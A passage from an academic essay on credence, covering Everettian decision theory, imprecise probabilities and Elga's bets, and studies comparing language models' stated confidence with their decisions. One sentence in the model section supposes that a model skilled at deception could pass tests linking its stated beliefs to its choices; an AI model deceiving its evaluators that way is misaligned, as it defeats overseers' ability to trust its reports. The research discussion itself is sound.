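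Greaves accepts that Edith's successors are briefly uncertain. After the measurement but before they look at the device, each knows that there are two of them but not which one she is. They have learned nothing that gives them reason to bet differently, so the bet on down is still worth £6 to them. If Greaves is right, Edith's price reflects how much she cares, and a second later the same price reflects how confident her successors are.

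Wilson gives Edith something to be uncertain about by treating each branch as a separate possible world that shares no part with the others. On this view, she already lives in just one of them and doesn't know which. He argues that the physics is compatible with both this picture and the usual one, and that we should choose between them by how useful they are to the theory as a whole.

### Preferences about the branching itself

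Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that once all the branches are real, a rational agent can have preferences about the whole pattern they form. He compares her with a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child gets less under the second option, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Edith might feel the same about a bet that enriches one successor at another's expense.

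In another of Price's examples, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg and a clinic offers him a new one. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with a leg missing. Price finds this disturbing, and no less disturbing if the ward is on a branch with a very low weight. When we take an ordinary risk, we can ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he will never exist. Edith is certain that her unlucky successors will exist, so Price asks why a low weight should make them matter less.

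Greaves replies that problems of fairness involve different people, whereas all of Edith's successors are Edith. Price answers that decision theory concerns what an agent cares about when she chooses, whether or not the choice will affect her. Greaves also argues, drawing on the philosopher David Papineau, that nobody has a deeper justification for letting chances guide ordinary choices either. An Everettian may therefore accept as a basic principle that we should care about our successors in proportion to their weights.

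An Everettian can reasonably take that position, but it concedes a good deal to Price. If Edith dislikes inequality between branches, she might pay only £4 for the bet on down without having misunderstood the physics, and that wouldn't show that she is less than two-thirds confident of anything.

### Testing the theory

Credences also change with evidence, and it is unclear whether weights that guide bets can help with this. Suppose that a second experimenter is sure Everett was right but thinks the weight of down is as likely to be 1/3 as 2/3. She measures one atom and sees "down". If weights work like ordinary probabilities, her credence that the weight is 2/3 should rise from 1/2 to

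(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

But she might reason that somebody was bound to see "down" on either hypothesis, so she has learned nothing about the weight. Price thinks this reasoning has considerable merit.

The rule has a stranger effect when the experimenter compares Everett's theory, on which both results are certain to occur, with a rival on which only one occurs and down has a chance of 2/3. If she starts with a credence of 1/2 in each theory, her credence in Everett's rises to 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 if she sees "down" and to 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 if she sees "up". Greaves thinks a rule that favours Everett whatever happens must be wrong. Price suggests that the fault may lie in Everett's theory instead. He imagines that researchers toss a coin and wake Sleeping Beauty on one of five days, chosen at random, if it lands heads, but on all five if it lands tails. If she wakes and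 learns that it is Thursday, it is tempting to conclude that tails is five times as likely as heads, because a Thursday waking was certain after tails but had a chance of only 1/5 after heads. The experimenter's reasoning seems to have the same form.

Greaves's main answer is a Dutch book argument. How much an agent cares about a branch determines what she will pay for bets on the result, just as a credence would. A bookmaker can therefore exploit her if she later revises her opinion of the theory in the wrong way. For example, the experimenter who is comparing two theories would sell a £1 bet on Everett's for £0.50 before the measurement and buy it back for at least £0.60 afterwards, losing money on every branch. But Greaves admits that the argument has no force against someone who insists that the results are irrelevant and never changes her credence in the theory. Price adds that it assumes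 an Everettian has betting prices, which a sceptic about decisions in a branching universe won't grant.

Wallace set the question of evidence aside in 2009. His 2012 book contains a further theorem, which March describes, about a rational agent who isn't sure that Everett was right. By this theorem, her preferences fit credences that she updates by the ordinary rule, and her credence in each result, given that Everett's theory is true, equals that result's weight.

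In 2014 Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued that the Deutsch–Wallace argument either conflicts with ordinary learning from experience or is redundant. If Edith repeats her measurement a hundred times, some successor will see "up" every time, on a branch of weight (1/3)¹⁰⁰. As long as that successor believes the theory, the argument implies that she should keep paying £6 for a bet on "down", despite everything she has seen. Successors on typical branches see "down" about two-thirds of the time, so they would bet by the weights even without the argument. James Read replied that the unlucky successor would stop believing the theory, so the argument would no longer apply to her. But he largely accepted the charge of redundancy, which Brown and Ben Porath call a serious challenge.

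March rejects both charges. On her reading, the theorem fixes only Edith's credence in "down" on the supposition that Everett's theory is true and the atom is in a certain state. Someone who sees "up" a hundred times can keep that conditional credence, and because of it she should lose confidence in the supposition. March also argues that the theorem isn't redundant for Ediths with typical results, because without it Everett's theory doesn't predict any particular frequencies, so the frequencies they observe couldn't support the theory.

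This is a good answer to Dawid and Thébault but, as March makes clear, it relies on defining credence by preferences. Someone who thinks there is more to confidence than a willingness to bet can agree that Edith should pay £6 and still ask why seeing "down" should affect her opinion of the physics. An Everettian could avoid the question by adding the Born rule to the theory as a postulate. March accepts that this would be coherent, but doing so would abandon the aim of interpreting quantum mechanics without adding to it.

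## The undecided agent who must choose

Edith knows the weight of each branch, so she has a definite number to bet by, but most people who have to decide something don't. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A passer-by has no clear answer to how confident she should be that the next object will be toothpaste too. She has no statistics about bags like this one and no symmetry to appeal to, and 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. If a biased coin had landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, by contrast, she should be about 83% confident of heads next time. Even with almost no evidence, she should be about 50% confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even.

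Many philosophers think she should then have an imprecise credence, which we represent with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Call the passer-by Sally, after an agent in Elga's paper, and suppose her probabilities for toothpaste run from 0.1 to 0.8.

### Every choice as a bet

Sally may deny that she has a precise credence, but she still has to act. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, quotes Nate Soares's claim that "every decision in life involves a 'bet' of sorts". Even delaying a decision is part of the bet. Soares grants that people can't generate precise credences, but adds that "we still have to cash out our uncertainty" when we act. One could easily go on to claim that Sally's choice reveals a precise credence, whether or not she admits to one.

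Soares is right that nobody can avoid choosing. Even the puritan who refuses all bets has to decide whether to bring in the hay. But a single choice reveals very little, as with the £0.70 bet on rain. Suppose Sally, who values every dollar equally, pays $45 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste and nothing otherwise. Any precise credence from 0.45 up would explain her choice. If she refuses the ticket at $60, any credence up to 0.6 would explain that. Other choices reveal even less. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz (2022) imagines someone in a $3,000 suede coat whose probabilities for rain run from 0.1 to 0.8. Every probability in that range is high enough to justify taking an umbrella.

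A behaviourist can reply that he is interested in all of Sally's dispositions. Suppose that she has to choose between the ticket and cash at every price, and that she would take the ticket if the sum were below $45 and the cash if it were above. Only a credence of 0.45 fits these choices, and Savage's conditions on preferences require her to have some such ranking. But if she has to choose at every price, and doesn't choose erratically, she has to switch somewhere. The switch shows that she has a precise credence only if she couldn't have made these choices without one. She might have picked a cut-off just to get through the questions, and might pick $60 tomorrow with no new evidence.

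If Sally is free to decline, her imprecision can show in what she does. She will buy the ticket for less than $10 and sell it for more than $80, and between those prices she may do neither. A behaviourist could define imprecise credences by such gaps. But the bettor who owned £1 and had a credence of exactly 0.5 in rain also had such a gap, because she was poor. So the behaviourist would again have to know what Sally wants before he could tell what she believes.

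### What the interval represents

As DiGiovanni explains, if someone with an imprecise credence like Sally's is asked whether a proposition is more likely than not, less likely than not or exactly as likely as not, her answer is "none of the above". Her interval is not a margin of error around a true credence that she hasn't yet worked out. Unlike Sally, someone with a credence of 0.5 would think toothpaste more likely than not given the slightest evidence for it. If Sally glimpses something white in the bag, her probabilities might shift to a range from 0.12 to 0.82. She has learned something, but the range still includes 0.5, so her answer is still "none of the above".

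DiGiovanni admits that the exact endpoints, 0.1 and 0.8, are arbitrary, because beliefs are vaguer than any set of numbers, but thinks that the interval is less arbitrary than a single number such as 0.45. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton asks what we would think of a friend who put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision. One of his readers suggests instead that the number seems silly because, although it is about as accurate as 0.5, the extra digits suggest that the friend would hardly change his opinion if he learned more. That explanation doesn't require imprecise credences, but it also doesn't tell us what Sally should think about the bag.

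### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in 1961 in which a common pair of choices fits no precise credences at all. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
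| I | Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| II | Black | 0 to 60 | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather have I than II, and IV than III. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. Lennertz sets out why no probability function fits, following the philosopher Seamus Bradley. Suppose that someone who chooses this way maximises expected utility, values the prize equally whatever the colour, and has credences r, b and y in red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II requires

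r > b

and preferring IV to III requires

b + y > r + y

If we subtract y from both sides, we get b > r, which contradicts the first inequality.

The urn is therefore a problem for the claim that each choice reveals a precise credence. Since a third of the balls are red, the first choice would reveal a credence in black below 1/3 and the second a credence above 1/3, although the agent learned nothing about the urn between the choices.

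An imprecise credence in black, running from 0 to 2/3, fits both choices if we add a suitable decision rule. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that people should choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Anyone who follows this rule will choose I and IV, as the last column of the table shows. But someone with a credence of exactly 1/3 in each colour could make the same choices because she dislikes unknown odds. Ellsberg wrote that such a person "does not actually expect the worst", but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than his best estimates indicate. We can't tell from the choices alone whether someone has precise credences and an unusual way of using them, or imprecise ones.

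### Elga's two bets

Elga accepts that imprecise credences seem reasonable in a case like the bag, but argues that a perfectly rational agent never has them. Suppose Sally's probabilities for rain tomorrow run from 0.1 to 0.8. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Somebody offers her Bet A, then offers her Bet B as soon as she has decided about Bet A. She knows in advance that she will get both offers and that her opinion about the rain won't change between them.

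| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.1 | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she takes both bets, she is certain to gain $5. She needn't take both, because someone confident of rain will do better to take only B. But Elga thinks it would be irrational to reject both, since she can see beforehand that taking both is better whatever the weather. An agent with a precise credence who maximises expected utility never rejects both. She wants A if her credence in rain is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions.

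An imprecise agent needs some other rule. A natural one is that she must choose one option over another only if it has the higher expected utility by every probability in her range. Bet A is good by some of Sally's probabilities and bad by others, so she may reject it. She may reject B for the same reason, and so turn down a certain $5. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule also has her reject both bets if she considers them one at a time, because the lowest expected gain of each is negative. Their rule explains the usual choices about the urn, but it also leads to the choices that Elga condemns. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted a consequence of this kind, because he saw no reason why an agent should use the same probabilities in two separate decisions. Elga finds that implausible but says he has no further argument against it.

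A stricter rule would have Sally bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range. For the bag that is 0.45, so she should pay up to $45 for the ticket. She will then never reject both A and B. But her credence was supposed to be imprecise because her evidence didn't support any exact number, and Elga thinks it would be just as strange if her evidence supported an exact price.

Elga then looks for a rule on which Sally may reject B when nobody has offered her A, but may not reject both. One idea is that acting narrows her credence. If she rejects A, her range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and she will then want B. This would suit someone who thinks choices reveal credences, since her credence would at least fit her choice afterwards. But it means that a woman who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket becomes confident of rain by putting on the poncho. She has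 learned nothing about the weather, so Elga rejects the idea.

Sally might instead plan to accept B when she rejects A, or we might say that rejecting A and rejecting B are each permissible but that doing one after the other is not. Elga has the same objection to both. Once A is gone, taking or refusing B has the same consequences it would have had if nobody had mentioned A. Sally cares only about those consequences, so refusing B can't be rational in one case and irrational in the other. He thinks "Don't break plans!" is no better as a principle of rationality than "Don't break mirrors!" if she doesn't mind breaking plans.

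A commenter in an online discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* suggests that Sally should look ahead. If she rejects A, she might end up rejecting both bets, because she will still be free to reject B. Accepting A rules that out, so she has a reason to accept it that she wouldn't have if it were the only offer. This avoids Elga's objection to plans, because it doesn't require her to treat B differently once A is no longer available. The drawback is that it also rules out rejecting A and then accepting B, even though that would leave her with a bet she could reasonably have taken on its own. Giving up imprecise credences seems worse.

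Elga also tries to draw a conclusion about belief from a premise about action. He assumes that a state of belief can be perfectly rational only if there is a satisfactory account of how to act on it, but he doesn't assume that credences are dispositions to act. He allows that Sally's evidence might permit any of several precise credences, as long as she has one of them.

### Acting on a probability without believing it

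Sarah Moss, whose view Lennertz develops, replied that an imprecise agent can maximise expected utility. When the agent acts, she has to identify with one of the probabilities in her range, but she may identify with a different one later. In Moss's example, your elderly mother will move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. One day you lean towards your own home, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles, because your mother would use the buses. The next morning you lean towards your sister's, so you refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, because you expect to visit. Making both trades would have left you one ticket better off, but Moss thinks it isn't irrational to refuse both, because you had second thoughts in between. Rejecting both of Elga's offers seems irrational because people can't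 usually have second thoughts in the moment between them.

Moss doesn't explain in detail what identifying with a probability is. Lennertz takes it to be *accepting* that the proposition has that probability, which philosophers already distinguish from believing it. To accept something is to take it for granted in a particular inquiry. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and a student may accept Newton's laws to work out where a ball will land, though neither believes what they accept. People can accept something for practical reasons, and can accept its opposite in another setting. Sally can likewise accept that the probability of rain is 0.7, and act on it, while her credence still runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

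Moss denied any real difference between the precise state someone identifies with and the one she has. Lennertz thinks there is a difference, and that it lets us avoid behaviourism about credence. On this view, Sally's imprecise credence stays the same when the probability she accepts changes.

Someone can even accept a probability outside her range. Suppose your credence that the keys are in your office is between 0.01 and 0.05, but your partner won't help you search unless you grant a probability of 0.25. If you need the help, it is reasonable to accept 0.25 and search accordingly. Lennertz also considers a fan who knows that her evidence makes it either 99% or 1% likely that her team won last night, but can't work out which. She will get $100 for guessing the result correctly, and can first pay $20 to phone a friend who knows it. On either probability, the better guess is worth $99 and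 phoning is worth only $80. But phoning seems sensible, and Lennertz explains this by saying she accepts a probability of about 0.5, at which a guess is worth $50. An observer who read her credence off the phone call would put it between 0.2 and 0.8. A defender of precise credences will say the observer is right, because someone who has no idea which way her evidence points *is* about 50% confident. This seems at least as natural as Lennertz's account. The keys are a better example, since nobody would say that your partner's demand has made you more confident.

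Lennertz applies the account to both Elga's bets and Ellsberg's urn. He allows people to assume a low probability for black in the first urn choice and a high one in the second, because a preference for known odds leads to different assumptions in the two inquiries. Changing one's assumption between A and B would be fickle, he says, because those bets don't differ in this way. But a cautious Sally could also say that she dislikes unknown odds. Rejecting a bet guarantees that she neither wins nor loses, so she might assume that rain is likely when she considers A and unlikely when she considers B, and reject both. Lennertz needs a further reason to call her fickle but not the person at the urn.

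This weakens his answer to Elga but not his distinction between accepting and believing. Someone can act on a precise probability that isn't her credence, as the student acts on Newton's laws. So even if every rational choice requires a precise probability, it doesn't follow that every rational chooser has a precise credence.

### The dispute over best guesses

The question has practical consequences for effective altruists, who try to help others in the ways that do the most good. Some of them set their priorities by effects on the distant future. DiGiovanni's main example is campaigning for a pause in the development of AI. A pause might allow time to make the technology safe, or it might give an advantage to developers who ignore the pause. Someone who has considered both possibilities may be unable to say whether a pause would make a catastrophe more or less likely. If you forced her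 to guess, she would say less likely, but the guess seems so arbitrary to her that she doubts it is her opinion.

DiGiovanni defines credences as the weights we give to possibilities according to how plausible we find them, which we use to make decisions. He distinguishes them from the betting odds we would accept and from any probabilities that would make sense of our preferences as Savage's theorem describes. So the need to choose doesn't persuade him that the campaigner has a precise credence. He adds that people can choose for reasons other than total consequences. If the campaigner can't tell which option would do more good in the long run, she might decide by a rule against dishonesty or a duty to relieve present suffering, and then we couldn't infer from her choice which consequences she expects.

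DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on the basis of all its consequences, because we understand those consequences too poorly to compare them. The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument in August 2026 and received 76 essays. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds, though DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. The title of one shortlisted essay, Michael Dickens's *Reasons to act on your best guess*, states a common answer to DiGiovanni, that altruists should act as if they had precise probabilities even if they can't say what those are.

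Taken literally, this is a rule for action, and a person can follow it without believing anything about what credences are. On Lennertz's account, for example, the campaigner could accept a probability of 0.6 that a pause would help and plan accordingly. Her critics would need behaviourism, or some other link between choice and belief, only if they also concluded that 0.6 is, or ought to be, her credence.

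The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, distinguishes the two. He grants that credences may be imprecise, and proposes excluding any option that isn't best by at least one probability in the agent's range. For Sally, this excludes rejecting both bets. The agent can find an option that passes this test by using the probability she would give if forced to name one. Clifton, another of the judges, answered that such an option may be terrible by other probabilities in the range, so being best by one of them is too weak a reason to override other moral considerations. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring how strongly one option beats another by the difference between the midpoints of their expected value ranges, divided by half the sum of the ranges' widths. Accepting A then beats rejecting it by 3.75/8.75, or about 0.43, and accepting B beats rejecting it by about 0.14,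 so Sally would take both. But on this measure the $100 ticket stops being worth buying at exactly $45, and Elga found that kind of exact cutoff strange in the midpoint rule.

A rule for action still needs a justification. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) describes the pragmatic justification, which is that agents who act on precise best guesses do better than agents who treat their options as incomparable. DiGiovanni objects that we can't say which agents do better on average without assuming probabilities for the situations they will face, and the two sides disagree about which probabilities to use. Elga's bets avoid this objection, because taking both is better than taking neither whatever the probability of rain. But they support only consistency. Someone who always acted as if a pause had a 0.4 chance of helping would avoid Elga's complaint just as well as someone who always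 used 0.6, even though the two might campaign on opposite sides.

To recommend 0.6, the critics have to argue that it is a better estimate. Gregory Lewis argues this way when he says that our intuitions about which actions are best are at least slightly more reliable than chance. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of this for the distant future, and that it is unclear how much the success of short-term forecasts should count. Neither needs behaviourism here, because they disagree about what the evidence supports.

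## The language model that states, bets and computes probabilities

Sally has no number for her confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, but a language model can have several. A language model is a neural network that estimates, for a given text, how likely each word is to come next (strictly each *token*, which may be only part of a word). It writes by picking a word according to those estimates, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, and the results can differ.

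Suppose a model reads a patient's profile, and we want its credence that the patient has chronic kidney disease.

| Method | What the model does | Suggested credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability | Writes "30%" | 0.3 |
| Look up the next word | Gives "Yes" a probability of 0.08 when it must answer at once | 0.08 |
| Ask repeatedly | Reasons first, then answers "Yes" in 2 of 100 trials | 0.02 |
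| Offer bets | Risks 1 point to gain 9 if the patient is ill, but not to gain 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Look inside | Has internal activity that a second program scores at 0.22 for "this patient is ill" | 0.22 |

Unlike the Zen monk, a language model is available for experiments, and in some ways it is easier to study than a person. We can read its disposition to write "Yes" directly from its next-word probabilities, whereas we can only estimate a person's disposition to say "yes". Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that asking people for their beliefs can affect what they do next, but researchers can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Neither answer can then influence the other, the way the offer of a bet influenced the insomniac.

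### Reading confidence off words

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. Those researchers want models to be honest and worry that a model could state accurate probabilities just by imitating a well-calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if the model might have confidence of its own for its statements to match. But Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods would detect such confidence.

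A model that states 30% may state 25% next time, because it picks its words partly at random. Asking many times shows how its answers vary, but the variation depends on the *temperature*, a setting the user chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words with the probabilities it has computed. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, so if "Yes" had 0.6 and "No" had 0.4, it now answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Near 0, it answers "Yes" almost every time. Presumably, changing this setting doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the typical setting in training, but they think that even then we lack a reason to believe that the frequencies reflect confidence.

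There is also reason to think that how often a model gives an answer doesn't match its credence in that answer. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain who has to answer yes or no should say "yes" every time, not seven times in ten. So a model that almost never answers that a patient is ill might still have a credence of 0.3 that he is.

Next-word probabilities have a different problem because they are assigned to words, not propositions. Suppose we ask a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "Sure" 0.1, "No" 0.2, "Probably" 0.05 and irrelevant words the rest. Its credence might be 0.6, or 0.7 if we add up the words that mean yes, or 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, if we count only words that affirm or deny. Keeling and Street object that "Probably" expresses an opinion too, and that it isn't clear how to combine a 5% chance of writing "Probably"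 with a 60% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

Keeling and Street conclude that models may have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and, even if models do have them, the usual attributions could be generally false. Their objections are good reasons not to define a model's credence by any one of these numbers. They are weaker against the measurement view, since imperfect measures can be trusted when several that work in different ways agree, as with thermometers.

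### Comparing statements with choices

Statements and choices don't always agree. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. With a credence of c in its answer, a model that wants points should answer only if

c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

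If the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. On a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, the models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 0.51, but only 19% of its decisions were right given its stated confidence. Its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.69. If it had acted on its stated confidence, the score would have been almost 0. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

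An agent that believed its own statements but cared more about giving an answer than about points would behave in the same way, so we can't conclude from this behaviour that the models don't believe theirs. This is the umbrella problem again. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, and telling a model to care about points doesn't guarantee that it will.

Yamin and colleagues therefore devised tests that don't assume any particular utilities. The first is that once we know the probability a model states, its decision shouldn't help us predict who is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses the disease in half of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the others, it fails the test, because its choices contain information that its statements leave out. The second is that as the stated probability rises,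 the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if a roughly rational agent who really had the stated credences could have behaved the same way. They have to assume that the agent's utilities depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill. Otherwise any behaviour would fit, because we could always say that the agent likes to diagnose patients with that profile.

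The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first test, though often not by much. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6% for the others. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one failed. So the stated probabilities captured most, but not all, of what guided the decisions. Even passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes what it states, since a model that was good enough at deception could also pass them.

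Other studies also find a close but imperfect match. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) inferred five models' beliefs from their actions and found a correlation of 0.76 with the beliefs the models stated. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked fictional coins on their answers. Answers with stakes of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those with tiny stakes were right much less often. The size of a stake therefore helps predict whether an answer is right, but it could do so without expressing a belief.

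Training can also improve a model's decisions without making its stated probabilities much more accurate. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for making good decisions from tables of data, weather reports and clinical notes. Its decisions improved, but its stated probabilities became only slightly more accurate. When they rewarded it for accurate probabilities instead, its probabilities improved, but its decisions improved much less. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model trained on decisions may have learned to go straight from evidence to action without forming a belief.

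If a behaviourist says that this model has good credences but reports them badly, the reports still count as behaviour, so the model's dispositions as a whole don't fit those credences. The case is also a problem for the argument from acting to believing, because training made the model's choices more rational without giving it the opinions that would normally explain them.

### One number behind sixteen answers

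Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each of a model's outputs as an imperfect sign of a single hidden degree of belief, *z*. If the model behaves as though it had such a belief, an observer who infers *z* from some of its outputs should be able to predict the others.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For each case there were sixteen questions. Three asked how likely the proposition was, in the form of a number, a verbal scale and a choice of ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve came in matched sets of three, like this one:

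- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs nine times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

An agent that follows the instructions and maximises expected utility will say yes to all three when its credence is above 10% and no when it is below. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

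Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability a model states varies around *z*, and that for each yes-or-no question

log odds of "yes" = a + b × (log odds of *z*)

where b is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers a and b determine the threshold at which the model is as likely to say yes as no, and b also determines how sharply it switches there. Suppose that *z* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. The odds are 1 to 4 for *z* and 1 to 9 for the threshold, so the first are 2.25 times the second. If b is 1, the model says yes with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If b is 4, the odds are 2.25⁴, about 26 to 1, and it says yes 96% of the time.

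They estimated these numbers separately for each model and domain, then tested them on the one-fifth of cases they had set aside. For each of these cases, they worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

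For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would order half correctly. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions that differed from those used for estimation in form (bets, for example), in domain, or in both. For the most capable models, the ordering was nearly perfect, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

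For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. So stated probabilities seem to be a much better measure of credence than Keeling and Street feared. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, a pattern that resembles an aversion to gambling. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

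These results don't show that a single state produces all sixteen answers. If sixteen competent doctors who had never met each answered one question about the same patients, one number per patient would also predict their answers well. The doctors would all be responding to the same symptoms, but no one doctor's belief would produce all the answers.

A further experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked questions after each piece of reasoning. The facts of the case stayed the same, so the pieces of reasoning differed only by chance. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning. So something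 in the reasoning moves statements and decisions together, as a belief would. But the belief may then belong to the model in one conversation and not to the trained network, which can produce different opinions in different conversations.

### Looking for coherent credences

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's confidence in different propositions fits any coherent credence function. They point out that good calibration doesn't show coherence, since a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. Their main experiments used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which answered each question sixteen times. They measured its confidence in an answer by asking for a probability, by comparing the next-word probabilities of "True" and "False", and by counting how often it gave that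 answer.

| Measure | Stated probability | Next word | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 1 of the total confidence in rival answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average departure from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Ability to tell right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The model's stated probabilities for rival answers added up to about 6 on average, so it is far less coherent than Ida, whose credences in rain and no rain added up to 1.6. But the model stated each probability just after giving that answer, so some of the excess may be disagreement between conversations, like that between six people who are each sure of a different answer. Frequencies add up to 1 automatically, so the zero in the table isn't evidence of coherence.

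The product rule applies to two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?" Matta and colleagues compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step when they told it the city. They reason that the whole question is harder, so the model should never be more confident on it than on the second step. By the frequency measure, the model was more confident on the whole question in 31% of cases. The five other models with results on this measure ranged from 14% to 40%.

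Matta and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement may be at fault, because they only assume that the frequency of an answer equals the model's credence in it. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. A coherent agent can also fail the test. Suppose Nadia is 90% confident that the author was born in Chicago, and knows who the mayor of Chicago is. She is then at least 90% confident of her answer to the whole question. If we tell her that the author was born in Boston, she can't decide between two names for the mayor and is only 50% confident of either. Her credences are coherent even though she was wrong about where the author was born. So the figure of 31% doesn't show how often the model was incoherent unless we also know how often it was wrong or unsure about the first step.

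The effect of rewording is better evidence of a problem. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased a question, the frequency of the model's answer changed by 0.163 on average, although the proposition was the same. Either the model's confidence depends on the wording, which Ramsey would have called absurd, or the frequency isn't a good measure of it.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, though models with extra training on a narrow task often do. This tests plain answers, so a model with incoherent probabilities could still pass.

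How coherent a model's stated probabilities are also seems to be separate from how well they match its decisions. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probability a model stated for an illness equalled the average of the probabilities it stated for that illness given each possible further finding, weighted by how likely it considered each finding. The two figures were typically far apart, and the models whose statements best matched their decisions weren't necessarily more coherent, so a model can apparently be guided by probabilities that break the laws of probability.

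### What theories of belief imply

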